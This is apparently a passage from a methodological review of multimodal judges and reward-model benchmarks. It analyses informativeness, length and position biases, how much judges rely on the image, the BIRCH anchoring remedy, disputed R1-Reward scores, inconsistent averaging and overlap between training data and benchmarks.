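The main example is a photo of a park bench, with a question asking for the name of the park. Human annotators chose the answer that correctly states that no name is visible. The VLM judge picked the other answer, which gives a name and claims that it is on the bench. When the same VLM had to answer the question itself, it replied that the image didn't show the name.

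Zou and colleagues call an answer more informative if it goes further beyond a minimal reply, by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. To label the pairs, they gave GPT-4o the question and both answers, but not the image. It had to pick the more informative answer, without ties, based on helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and ignore correctness. People who did the same task on 100 pairs from each benchmark agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of the pairs from one and 94% from the other.

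On 32% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, the chosen answer is the less informative one, so a preference for detail misleads the judge. The informativeness bias is a judge's accuracy on the other pairs minus its accuracy on these misleading pairs. GPT-4o got 85.3% of the other pairs right but only 26.3% of the misleading ones, a bias of 59.0 points.

The bias determines how quickly a judge's accuracy falls as misleading pairs become more common. If s is their share of the benchmark, GPT-4o's expected accuracy is

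accuracy = 85.3 − 59.0 × s

This gives about 66% with s = 0.32, which is GPT-4o's actual score, and about 56% with s = 0.5. When Zou and colleagues randomly removed pairs until half of the remaining ones were misleading, judges fell to around 55%. Whether this balanced figure better reflects real performance, as they say, depends on how the judge is used. A developer whose pairs resemble the original benchmark should expect 66%. The balanced figure is more useful as a warning that the score could be lower on other pairs.

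More informative answers are usually longer, so part of the bias could be a preference for length. GPT-4o's accuracy was 32.9 points higher when the chosen answer was the longer of the two. To remove this effect, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordier phrasing but no new information. They kept the pairs whose answers then differed in length by at most five words. The table gives each judge's informativeness bias in points, before and after this step.

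| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, before | After | VL-RewardBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 52.9 | 40.2 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 42.3 |

Most of the bias remains, so length alone can't explain it. But padding probably makes an answer worse as well as longer. On the misleading pairs, the padded answer is usually the chosen one, so a judge that penalizes repetition would get more of those pairs wrong, and the 44.6 points for GPT-4o could be somewhat too high. Zou and colleagues also call informativeness the root cause of length bias, but their experiment can't establish this because it varies length while holding informativeness fixed and never does the reverse.

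### Pairs that text can settle

A rule that always picks the more informative answer would get 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs right. The best of the eight judges in Zou and colleagues' main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 67.6%. The rule never uses the image, since GPT-4o labeled informativeness from the text. Judges can do well on this benchmark without the image partly because the annotators usually preferred the more informative answer.

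This preference is often reasonable. In one pair, a user asks for the make of a car and both answers say Volkswagen, but the chosen one also mentions the charging cable. A judge can't tell from the text whether the car is a Volkswagen, but if it isn't, both answers are wrong. In another pair, a user asks what fills a boy's balloon. The chosen answer says a light gas, while the rejected one has more detail but never says what is inside. A judge with perfect vision could give the same verdict on this pair with or without the image, and if every pair were like it, the judge's image reliance score would be zero.

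Some pairs also contain clues to the chosen answer that have nothing to do with quality. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model without any images, and it still picked the chosen answer in 99.5% of held-out POVID pairs. VL-RewardBench took some of its hallucination pairs from POVID.

A low image reliance score can thus occur because the judge doesn't use the image or because the pairs don't require it. Having people judge the same pairs without the image would help show which is the case. If they also picked the chosen answer about 65% of the time, GPT-4o's similar score would be no cause for concern.

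### Changed verdicts that cancel out

The image reliance score is the share of verdicts that the image corrects minus the share that it makes wrong. GPT-4o's one-point difference on MLLM-as-a-Judge could mean that the image corrected 1% of its verdicts and made none wrong. It could also mean that the image changed 68% of all verdicts, correcting about 34.5% and making about 33.5% wrong.

There is evidence that seeing the image makes judges more accurate on some pairs and less accurate on others. Every judge's informativeness bias was larger without the image, by up to 18.6 points. For a judge with GPT-4o's overall scores on MLLM-as-a-Judge and an 18.6-point increase in bias without the image, seeing the image would have raised accuracy on the misleading pairs by about 14 points and lowered it on the others by about 5. At least 8% of the judge's verdicts would have changed, although its overall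 accuracy moved by only one point.

Such a judge uses the image, but not well. Seeing the image makes it less likely to pick the more informative answer, which raises its accuracy when that answer is wrong and lowers it when that answer is right. A judge that used the image well should improve on both kinds of pair.

Zou and colleagues also report, as further support for their explanation, that image reliance is higher on the misleading pairs than on the others. This is the same result as the increase in informativeness bias without the image, which by definition equals the image reliance score on the misleading pairs minus the score on the others.

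### Do judges know better?

The park-bench example suggests that the judge could tell what was true but still preferred the more detailed answer. Zou and colleagues say this happens often, but they give examples rather than a rate.

One example suggests a slightly different explanation. A user asks what is written at the top of the left page of an open book. GPT-4o answered correctly by itself, giving a title about the traditions and foods of the Orthodox Catholic Church. As a judge, it rejected the answer that gave this title and wrote that the title was on the right page, as the longer, wrong answer claimed. The wrong answer apparently changed what GPT-4o reported seeing, so this doesn't seem to be a case of choosing a more detailed answer despite identifying it as wrong.

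Zou and colleagues had each judge answer the question first and then compare the two candidates with its own answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on the misleading pairs rose only from 26.3% to 31.8%, and its overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points because it started to reject true details that its own answer hadn't mentioned. The small gain is evidence against distraction as the main cause, because judges that usually know the right answer but get distracted should improve a lot when reminded of it. The judge's own answers may often have been wrong, or they may not have covered the detail on which the two candidates differed.

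### Why the human bias is zero

Zou and colleagues treat human annotators as having an informativeness bias of zero. This is true only by definition, because the annotators' verdicts are the labels, so the annotators are right on 100% of both the misleading pairs and the other pairs.

A new annotator would probably show some bias on this measure. Suppose everyone agrees on half of the pairs, and the more informative answer is the better one in two thirds of these. On the other half, 70% of people prefer the more informative answer and 30% prefer the other. If one person labels all the pairs and a second person from the same population judges them, the second person would match the label on about 85% of the ordinary pairs, where the label favors the more informative answer, and 67% of the misleading pairs, where it favors the other. The second person would then have a bias of about 18 points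 without having made any mistakes.

GPT-4o's bias of 59 points should be compared with the bias of new annotators, not with zero. But ordinary disagreement between people probably doesn't explain all of it, because GPT-4o was right on only 26.3% of the misleading pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

The labels also depend on researchers' corrections. Zou and colleagues found errors in both benchmarks and corrected them by hand before testing. In at least two of the four corrections they published, they switched the label from the more detailed answer to the less detailed one. In one, the original annotators had preferred an answer that put the number of flags at 27, while the corrected label is for one describing them as too many to count. The correction seems right, since the image contains far more than 27 flags, but each such change adds a pair on which choosing the more detailed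 answer is wrong.

Another published correction is harder to defend. The question is which way to push a red car to bring it closer to an American flag, and both answers say left. Since both are right or both are wrong, the pair can only test which explanation is better. A count of the corrections and results on the original labels would make it clearer how much the corrections affect the bias.

### BIRCH

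Zou and colleagues propose a remedy called BIRCH (Balanced Informativeness and CoRrectness with a Truthful AnCHor). The judge first checks both answers against the image, corrects their errors and removes claims that the image doesn't support. If one answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747 but the image isn't clear enough to tell, the judge changes this to "a commercial airliner". It then merges the corrected answers into a single reference, the anchor, and compares the original answers with it. Because the anchor keeps every true detail from both answers, the judge has less reason to reject a detail just because the anchor lacks it.

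| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, ordinary prompt | With BIRCH | VL-RewardBench, ordinary prompt | With BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 75.8% | 61.1% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 73.4% | 57.6% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3% | 75.1% | 59.5% | 64.5% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2% | 63.1% | 54.7% | 57.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2% | 59.5% | 44.8% | 47.3% |

All eight judges improved on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. Stronger models generally gained more, probably because they wrote better anchors. When GPT-5 rated the correctness of the texts, anchors by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.4, anchors by LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.7, and the original answers averaged 3.1 and 3.2.

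GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge rose by 19 points on the misleading pairs and 4.8 points on the others. About two thirds of its overall gain came from the misleading pairs. It still got only 45.3% of those right, and its bias was still 44.8 points. In one failure, the correct figure was 5,200 million likes, and the wrong answer gave 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied the wrong figure into its anchor and then picked the answer that matched it. In the balloon example, the anchor was accurate, but the judge still preferred the more detailed answer.

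BIRCH also gives the judge more computation, raising the time per pair from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds for one 8B model. Some of the gain could come from the extra step of writing out a careful comparison, whether or not the judge looks at the image while doing so. Running BIRCH without the image would test this, because if the gain disappeared, it must have come from looking at the image.

*MJ1* (2026), a paper on a judge trained with reinforcement learning to verify answers against images, also supports making judges check the image explicitly. It reports that a structured checking procedure improves accuracy even before training.

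### Newer judges

The eight judges in the BIRCH experiment don't include GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or any Claude model. They also don't include a scalar reward model, so it isn't clear how much scalar reward models' high scores on VL-RewardBench depend on the image.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026), which tested 26 VLMs as judges of single answers. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after the researchers replaced the image with a black or unrelated one, or the question with an unrelated one. A good judge should lower its score in all three cases. *MM-JudgeBias* divides the drop by the largest drop possible, so a fall from 9 to 5 counts as 0.5 and a fall from 9 to 1 counts as 1.

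| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with extended reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Many judges failed to detect when the image didn't match the answer, though almost all detected a mismatched question. GPT-5.1 had a drop of 0.30, so an answer it first scored at 9 would typically still get between 6 and 7 with an unrelated image. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better, so not all recent judges have this weakness.

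The black image is a less natural test, since a judge that can't see the image might assume the answer is correct. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with three judges and let them decline to give a score. GPT-5 mini declined on 17% of all samples. On the samples it still scored, its scores fell by an average of 0.15 when inputs were missing, compared with 0.22 when it had to give a score, so the lack of an option to decline doesn't explain its high scores.

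Telling the judge to inspect the question, image and answer in turn helped somewhat. Qwen3-VL-8B's average across the benchmark's nine tests rose from 0.66 to 0.73 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.61 to 0.65, while LLaVA-Critic-7B's hardly changed.

These results don't measure how much judges rely on the image when comparing a pair of answers. A judge could be too generous to both answers and still rank them correctly. In Multimodal RewardBench 2, for instance, GPT-5 correctly ranked about 84% of the reasoning pairs with text-only answers, which would probably be difficult without the images. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment by Zou and colleagues with newer judges to find out how much those judges rely on the image when comparing answers.

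### Length and the social bias pairs

Li and colleagues checked VL-RewardBench for differences in length, but GPT-4o's informativeness bias on it is still 58.6 points, almost exactly the same as on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Balancing length evidently doesn't stop a judge from preferring the more detailed answer.

A balanced benchmark can also contain a category where a judge's habit decides every pair. This seems to have happened with the 508 social bias pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, whose chosen answer is always "unclear". In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues built their judge on VLMs of several sizes. With the same method and training data, the 2B model got 99.8% of these pairs right and the 8B model got 18.7%.

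The smaller model is unlikely to understand social bias so much better. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to length. The 2B model's scores fall as answers get longer (a correlation of −0.57), while the 8B model's rise (+0.44). Eight repetitions of a shorter training procedure gave averages of 96.7% for the 2B model and 56.9% for the 8B model, so the 2B model's lead isn't due to chance, though its size evidently depends on training details.

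Length may not fully explain this pattern, because a model that gave the word "unclear" a high or low score would produce it too. Either way, the 508 pairs all test nearly the same tendency.

The social bias pairs make up only 11% of the 4,711 released pairs, but the difference between the two models on them moves the overall comparison by 8.7 points in the 2B model's favor. The 2B model scores 70.8% overall, against 65.9% for the 8B model. Without these pairs, the 8B model would lead by about 72% to 67%. A developer who chose by overall accuracy would therefore pick the model that does worse on the remaining pairs taken together.

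A benchmark builder also cannot assume that judges always favor longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models for text, found length biases in every model it tested, but in different directions. An older model favored longer answers, while several newer ones, trained on data designed to remove that preference, sometimes picked concise wrong answers over correct ones.

Preferring a longer answer isn't necessarily a bias, because the longer answer may be more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from completeness with two kinds of text pair. In 50 pairs, one answer is a wordier version of the other with no new facts. In 25 pairs, one answer is complete and the other is the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that judges only by length would pick the longer answer in both kinds of pair, while one that judges by content would do so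 only in the second. A Claude model came closest to judging by content. It slightly preferred the shorter answer when the facts were the same, and it picked the complete answer over the cut one 96% of the time.

Measuring length bias in only one direction can be misleading. *Lost in Translation* measures it by whether a judge prefers a longer but incorrect answer. A judge that guesses would pick that answer half the time, even with no preference for length. Chen and colleagues avoid this in their capability-oriented benchmark by including pairs where the correct answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. A judge that guesses does equally badly on both kinds of pair, and only a judge with a length preference does better on one kind.

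### Who wrote the answer, and whether it has pictures

Judges may also recognize the style of a particular model. Hu and colleagues found that in the three Multimodal RewardBench 2 tasks that involve generated images, the leading judges all did better on pairs whose answers came from different models than on pairs from the same model. For GPT-5, the difference reached 12.7 points on interleaved generation (82.1% against 69.4%).

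One possible reason judges do better on pairs from different models is that they can use the stronger model's style to guess which answer is better. But answers from two models also usually differ more in quality than two attempts by one model, so these pairs should be easier even for a judge that ignores style. Comparing the two kinds of pairs doesn't separate these explanations.

On the reasoning task, the closest to VQA, the difference largely disappears:

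| Judge | Same-model pairs | Different-model pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 57.4% | 57.3% |

Only about 250 of the reasoning pairs are same-model pairs, so each figure in the first column has a margin of error of around six points. The results are still some evidence that these judges don't depend much on recognizing the stronger model when an answer key determines the label. However, Lee and colleagues found that judges tended to score their own answers higher than other models' answers.

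The preference for answers with pictures, described earlier, is much clearer. In the reasoning pairs where only one answer contains pictures, GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when that answer was the chosen one and 38.9% when it was the rejected one, a gap of 49.3 points. The gap was 27.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.9 for Gemini 3 Pro. Some judges had even larger gaps, including GPT-4.1, which almost always picked the answer with pictures. The published results imply that its gap was about 73 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had no gap, but it also did worse than guessing on these pairs.

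This gap resembles the informativeness bias, except that judges favor pictures instead of detail. Hu and colleagues balanced the pairs, so always picking the answer with pictures doesn't raise a judge's overall score. In MLLM-as-a-Judge, however, the more informative answer is the chosen one in 68% of pairs, so favoring it does raise the score.

### Controls a benchmark could report

The easiest control is to run every judge a second time without the image. Question-answering benchmarks already do this. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark for VLMs, removes the image but keeps the prompt and scoring rules the same, and in a separate test removes the question but keeps the image. The second test would also be useful for preference pairs, because a judge that can pick the chosen answer without the question is probably relying on style.

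Raw accuracy makes it hard to compare no-image results between benchmarks, because guessing already gives 50%. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing first:

blind retention = (accuracy without the image − guessing) / (accuracy with the image − guessing)

By this measure, GPT-4o keeps 94% of its above-chance accuracy without the image on MLLM-as-a-Judge, but 71% on VL-RewardBench. Correcting for chance can make a large difference. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, two sets of multiple-choice questions had similar ratios of raw accuracy without the image to raw accuracy with it, 0.83 and 0.85, but their blind retention was 0.27 and 0.66. The measure doesn't work for a judge whose accuracy with the image is 50% or lower, such as LLaVA-1.5-13B on VL-RewardBench.

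A benchmark should also report how many verdicts changed from wrong to right when the image was added and how many changed from right to wrong, since the two can cancel out in the overall accuracy. Verdicts vary somewhat between runs even with the same input, so two runs with the image are needed to show how many change for this reason alone.

For cues such as detail, length or pictures, a benchmark can report accuracy separately for pairs where the cue points to the chosen answer and pairs where it points to the rejected one. The mean of the two is what a judge would score if the cue were useless. For GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge, that mean is 55.8% with the ordinary prompt and 67.7% with BIRCH. A benchmark can also report the scores of simple rules, such as always picking the longer or more informative answer, to show how much a judge could gain without understanding the image.

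A stronger control would use each pair of answers with two images. For the restroom question, a benchmark builder could add a second photograph of a room with two sinks, four mirrors, sensor taps and matching hand dryers. The answer that lists three sinks and three mirrors is the chosen one for the first photo and the rejected one for the second. The wording of both answers stays the same, including the length, the amount of detail and the style of the model that wrote it. A judge that ignores the image would average 50%, however strongly it prefers one answer.

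## Turning pairwise choices into a ranking of judges

Published rankings of judges are usually tables of total scores, many of them copied from earlier papers. A judge's rank depends on how well it judges, but also on its training data and on how researchers presented the answers, interpreted its replies and averaged its results. Any of these can change which of two judges ranks higher.

### Combining the verdicts on one pair

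Suppose judge A ignores the order of the answers and is right on 66% of pairs. Judge B is right in both orders on 55% of pairs and wrong in both orders on 15%. On the other 30%, it picks whichever answer comes first.

| Scoring rule | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always shown first | 66% | 85% |
| Both orders shown, each verdict counted | 66% | 70% |
| Both orders shown, credit only if both verdicts are right | 66% | 55% |

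Hu and colleagues use the second rule. Li and colleagues take the majority of five verdicts, shuffling the order each time. Their method would also give B 70% on average, but with more noise, because on the pairs where B follows position, the majority depends only on which order came up more often. A benchmark of 1,250 pairs would have 375 of these, and chance would typically move B's score by about 0.8 points from run to run. Showing both orders removes this noise.

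The best rule depends on how a developer will use the judge. To relabel doubtful training pairs, *DT2IT-MRM* had several VLMs judge each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the votes were tied. Used alone in this way, B would keep 70% of the pairs and label 79% of those correctly (55/70), while A would keep every pair but label only 66% correctly. So B could be the better labeller for a developer who can spare the discarded pairs, despite its position bias.

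The number of verdicts per pair also affects a judge's score. GPT-4o's macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 60.3% with one verdict per pair and 62.7% with seven. In their main results, Li and colleagues used five verdicts, and GPT-4o scored 62.4%, just behind Gemini 1.5 Pro at 62.5%. Going from one verdict to seven therefore raised GPT-4o's score by 2.4 points, far more than the 0.1-point gap between first and second place.

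An ordinary scalar reward model needs none of these controls. The Molmo2-4B reward model in *You Only Judge Once* is an exception because it reads all the answers in one sequence, so each answer's score can depend on the answers before it. Its developers shuffled the answers during training to prevent a position bias, but checking whether that worked would still require testing the model with the answers in several orders.

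### The R1-Reward scores

R1-Reward is a 7B generative judge that writes a comparison of two answers and ends with the number of the better one, 1 or 2. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained it by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding it for ending with the right number. They reported 71.9% overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench, the highest of the judges they compared.

In April 2026 *DT2IT-MRM* reported that that test had always put the chosen answer before the rejected one and that the code for extracting verdicts was unreliable. R1-Reward often got stuck repeating itself, which left many replies without a verdict. New measurements with the released model gave much lower scores.

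| Benchmark | Original score | Score in *DT2IT-MRM* |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, overall | 71.9% | 50.8% |
| VL-RewardBench, macro | 71.4% | 46.6% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 82.2% | 53.0% |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 80.6% | 47.6% |

The fixed order could in principle explain the whole drop. If R1-Reward is right on 71.9% of pairs when the chosen answer comes first, it would have to be right on about 30% when it comes second to average 50.8%. That would be a very strong position bias, and the training data shouldn't have taught it one, since the correct choice was answer 1 as often as answer 2. But *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as the R1-Reward paper, had already described R1-Reward as highly sensitive to the order of the answers.

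Unreadable replies probably explain part of the drop too. In the new test, R1-Reward got 27.5% of the coding pairs in Multimodal RewardBench right. When answers are shuffled, position bias pulls a judge's accuracy towards 50% but not below it. If R1-Reward did no worse than guessing when it gave a verdict, at most 55% of its coding replies contained one. The new scores therefore partly measure how often the model finishes its reply, and a different prompt or a higher length limit might raise them.

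There is some evidence that R1-Reward judges better than those scores suggest. In *You Only Judge Once*, it picked the best of four answers on 58.8% of the prompts in MR²Bench-Image, where guessing would give 25%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the VLM it was trained from, scored 52.5%. On pairs of answers about videos, R1-Reward scored 61.2% and the same VLM 55.3%. These gains are modest, but a judge that had learned only to pick the first answer would be unlikely to make them if the answers were properly shuffled.

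For the three older benchmarks, though, *You Only Judge Once* copies R1-Reward's original scores and marks them as copied. These are three of the six scores in R1-Reward's average of 66.5%, which ranks it sixth among 18 judges. If the new scores replaced them, the average would be about 52% and R1-Reward would rank 17th.

The developers don't seem to have published a reply. The ICLR 2026 version of *R1-Reward*, by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), repeats the original gains in its abstract, but they may have written it before the criticism appeared.

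Voting over 15 verdicts per pair raised R1-Reward's overall accuracy from 71.9% to 76.5%, but it couldn't have fixed the original test. If the order of the answers never changes, a judge that favours the first answer picks it even more consistently when it votes. Zhang and colleagues also found that at least one of the 15 verdicts was right on nearly every pair, and took this as a sign that the model could potentially classify all of them. This isn't evidence of the model's ability, because 15 coin tosses would include the right verdict 99.997% of the time.

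### Weighted and unweighted averages

As noted earlier, the overall accuracy reported for BaseReward, a scalar reward model, doesn't match its category scores on VL-RewardBench. These are 68.6% for general requests, 92.2% for hallucination and 81.8% for reasoning, and weighting them by the number of pairs gives

(183 × 68.6 + 749 × 92.2 + 318 × 81.8) / 1,250 ≈ 86.1%

instead of the reported 82.2%. One possible explanation is that Zhang and colleagues swapped two columns, since R1-Reward's general and reasoning scores change places between two tables in the BaseReward paper. Swapping BaseReward's would give 84.7%, which is still too high. In fact no score for the two smaller categories between 68.6% and 81.8% could produce 82.2%. The hallucination pairs alone contribute 55.2 points, and the rest would add at least 27.5. So either the total or at least one category score must be wrong, or the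 researchers used a different set of pairs. R1-Reward's original scores have the same problem, with categories that imply 77.2% and a reported total of 71.9%.

This affects which model ranks first. The 8B model from *DT2IT-MRM* has an overall accuracy of 83.5%, which is above 82.2% but below 86.1%. BaseReward's macro accuracy is higher in either case, at 80.9% against 77.0%. BaseReward isn't public, so other researchers can't rerun it to settle the matter.

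Macro and overall accuracy can also rank two judges differently when every figure is correct. IXC-2.5-Reward gets 84.7% of the general pairs right, compared with 50.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but trails it by 10 points on hallucination. It leads Gemini by 7.5 points in macro accuracy but trails it by 1.4 points in overall accuracy.

A bigger problem is that some tables mix the two kinds of average. The Multimodal RewardBench tables in *BaseReward* and *DT2IT-MRM* give each judge seven category scores and a total, but don't calculate all the totals the same way. The last two columns below are new calculations from the published category scores, with weights based on the 4,711 released pairs.

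| Judge | Published total | Unweighted mean | Weighted by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 70.8% | 72.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.5% | 71.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.9% | 71.9% | 73.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.9% | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| BaseReward | 72.8% | 71.5% | 72.8% |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 74.4% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 75.3% |

The totals for the first four judges are unweighted means, and those for the last three are weighted. Weighting raises every score here by about one to two points, mainly because the VQA pairs are easy and make up a quarter of the benchmark. In the published column, BaseReward scores higher than the four judges above it. When all the judges are scored by the same method, weighted or unweighted, it falls behind Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and with weighting it only ties with GPT-4o.

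Such columns are sometimes mislabeled too. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of training datasets, the column for overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench contains unweighted means. It lists 73.2% for a model trained on RLAIF-V, but the model's category scores imply a weighted accuracy of 80.0%.

The same question arises when several benchmarks are combined. *DT2IT-MRM* reports both an unweighted mean over three benchmarks and the pooled accuracy over all 6,128 pairs. BaseReward leads GPT-5.2 by 11 points on the unweighted mean and by about one point on pooled accuracy. Multimodal RewardBench supplies 77% of the pooled pairs, and MM-RLHF-RewardBench less than 3%.

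Reported gains can also be ambiguous, because a percentage may mean either percentage points or a relative increase. *DT2IT-MRM* reports that its model leads BaseReward on Multimodal RewardBench by 8.9%, a relative gain equal to 6.5 points. Its 4.9% lead over the previous best open model is in points.

### How much a small benchmark can separate

A judge's score would differ somewhat on another sample of similar pairs. If it is right on a share p of n independent pairs, the standard error is

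√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a judge that is right on 90% of the 170 pairs in MM-RLHF-RewardBench, the standard error is 2.3 points, so a 95% range extends about 4.5 points either way. Each pair counts for 0.59 points. *DT2IT-MRM* describes its 7B model as trailing the best judge on this benchmark by only 0.58%, which is the difference between 155 and 156 correct pairs.

Two judges tested on the same pairs can be compared more precisely, because only the pairs on which they disagree matter. BaseReward gets 156 pairs right and the 8B DT2IT-MRM model gets 152. The evidence for BaseReward would be strongest if it got right every pair the other model did, plus four more. But even then, if the two were equally good, all four disagreements would favor the same judge one time in eight. With more disagreements, a net difference of four would be even weaker evidence. So this benchmark can't show which of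 the two is better.

Its real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because the 170 pairs come from only about 46 prompts. Several pairs can share an answer, and a judge that overrates that answer may get all of those pairs wrong. If the correlation between errors on the same prompt were 0.3, for example, the standard error would rise from 2.3 to about 3.1 points.

The larger benchmarks give more precise scores. The standard error is about 0.6 points on Multimodal RewardBench for a judge scoring in the low seventies. For the 8B DT2IT-MRM model on VL-RewardBench, it is about 1.0 point for overall accuracy and 1.5 points for macro accuracy. Macro accuracy is noisier because it gives a general pair about four times as much weight as a hallucination pair, and there are only 183 general pairs. It may still be the better measure for a developer who cares equally about the three categories,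 but a small lead in it is weaker evidence that one judge is better than another.

These figures don't account for differences in how researchers run a test. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Skywork-VL Reward gets 65.9% in *DT2IT-MRM* and 72.4% in *You Only Judge Once*, or 112 pairs correct versus 123. It is a scalar reward model, so neither the order of the answers nor a misread verdict can affect its score, which should be the same in both papers. The two teams may have resized the images differently or sampled different frames from the videos. The gap is almost three times the standard error for a judge scoring 90%.

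### Getting every pair of a prompt right

Acc+, the stricter measure in MM-RLHF-RewardBench, is the share of prompts for which a judge gets every pair right. A judge that swaps the second and third of four ranked answers gets five of the six pairs right but receives no credit for that prompt. Mistakes on close calls therefore lower Acc+ more than they lower ordinary accuracy.

Acc+ can separate judges with identical accuracy. In *DT2IT-MRM*, IXC-2.5-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think, a generative judge, both get 121 of the 170 pairs right, but IXC-2.5-Reward has an Acc+ of 50.0% (23 of 46 prompts) and UnifiedReward-Think has 39.1% (18 of 46). UnifiedReward-Think's errors must be spread over more prompts.

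The designs of the two judges may contribute to this. A scalar reward model's numbers always put the answers in a consistent order. A judge that compares two answers at a time can produce loops, as people's preferences sometimes do, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. At least one of its verdicts must then contradict the ranking. The scalar design has an advantage even when both judges guess at random. With four ranked answers, random rewards produce the right order once in 24 tries on average, while six coin tosses, one for each pair, are all correct once in 64.

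But Acc+ is much less precise than accuracy because it counts prompts instead of pairs. Each prompt counts for 2.2 points, and at a score of 80% the standard error is about 6 points. BaseReward's lead over the 8B DT2IT-MRM model, 80.4% to 71.7%, is a difference of only four prompts.

### Training on the benchmark's sources

A judge may also rank highly because its training data came from the same source as the benchmark. *DT2IT-MRM* trains reward models on equal numbers of pairs from different sources. The rows labeled "new pairs" are samples of the data built for that paper.

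| Training data | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs | 51.2% | 75.7% | 94.7% |
| 50,000 new pairs | 75.9% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| 83,000 RLAIF-V pairs | 77.9% | 71.9% | 72.4% |
| 83,000 new pairs | 76.3% | 79.1% | 76.5% |

The model trained on MM-RLHF scores higher on MM-RLHF-RewardBench than BaseReward or the finished DT2IT-MRM model, but barely above 50% on VL-RewardBench. Someone who saw only the MM-RLHF-RewardBench scores would think it was the best judge available. It could have scored well there without memorizing any test items, because the benchmark's answers came from the same models as the training answers, and the same annotators labeled both. The model may have learned patterns in those models' answers and the annotators' preferences.

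Such overlap is common among the top judges. R1-Reward's training set includes RLAIF-V, POVID, VLFeedback and WildVision, four of the five preference datasets that supplied pairs for VL-RewardBench. The training set also takes about 106,000 of its 200,000 pairs from MM-RLHF. BaseReward's 2.8 million pairs seem to include that whole training set as well as RLAIF-V, and the final DT2IT-MRM model uses the same five datasets in cleaned form.

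Zhang and colleagues say that MM-RLHF-Reward does well on MM-RLHF-RewardBench because its training data closely resembles the benchmark. They trained their own model, R1-Reward, on the same collection, so its score on that benchmark has the same problem. Their results on Multimodal RewardBench are more convincing because, by their account, it hardly overlaps with their data.

The usual remedy is decontamination, in which developers remove training items that also appear in the benchmark. The *DT2IT-MRM* researchers did this, and then added the existing datasets in two stages:

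| Training data | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs only | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| Plus RLAIF-V, POVID and VLFeedback | 82.1% | 79.4% | 82.4% |
| Plus WildVision and MM-RLHF | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

VL-RewardBench scores rose at both stages, each of which added some of the benchmark's source datasets. The MM-RLHF-RewardBench score fell slightly at the first stage, then rose by seven points when the second added MM-RLHF. The score on Multimodal RewardBench, which took no pairs from these datasets, hardly changed. The researchers also cleaned the model's earlier training data at each stage, so the new datasets may not be the only cause of these changes. But the pattern is what one would expect if decontamination left much of the advantage in place.

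Removing shared items still leaves pairs built by the same methods. The remaining POVID pairs, for example, still contain the kinds of clues described earlier that let a reward model pick the chosen answer without images. A check for identical items may also miss a different question about the same image, and it doesn't cover the data the underlying VLM was trained on before its developers turned it into a judge.

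Benchmark scores can influence a model even if it isn't trained on the benchmark's pairs. Zhang and colleagues tried seven versions of the layers that turn BaseReward's internal state into a number. The versions scored between 87.1% and 92.9% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The researchers kept the one with the best scores on this benchmark and VL-RewardBench, then reported the finished model's results on the same benchmarks. Some of the differences between the seven were probably luck, so choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as any real improvement.

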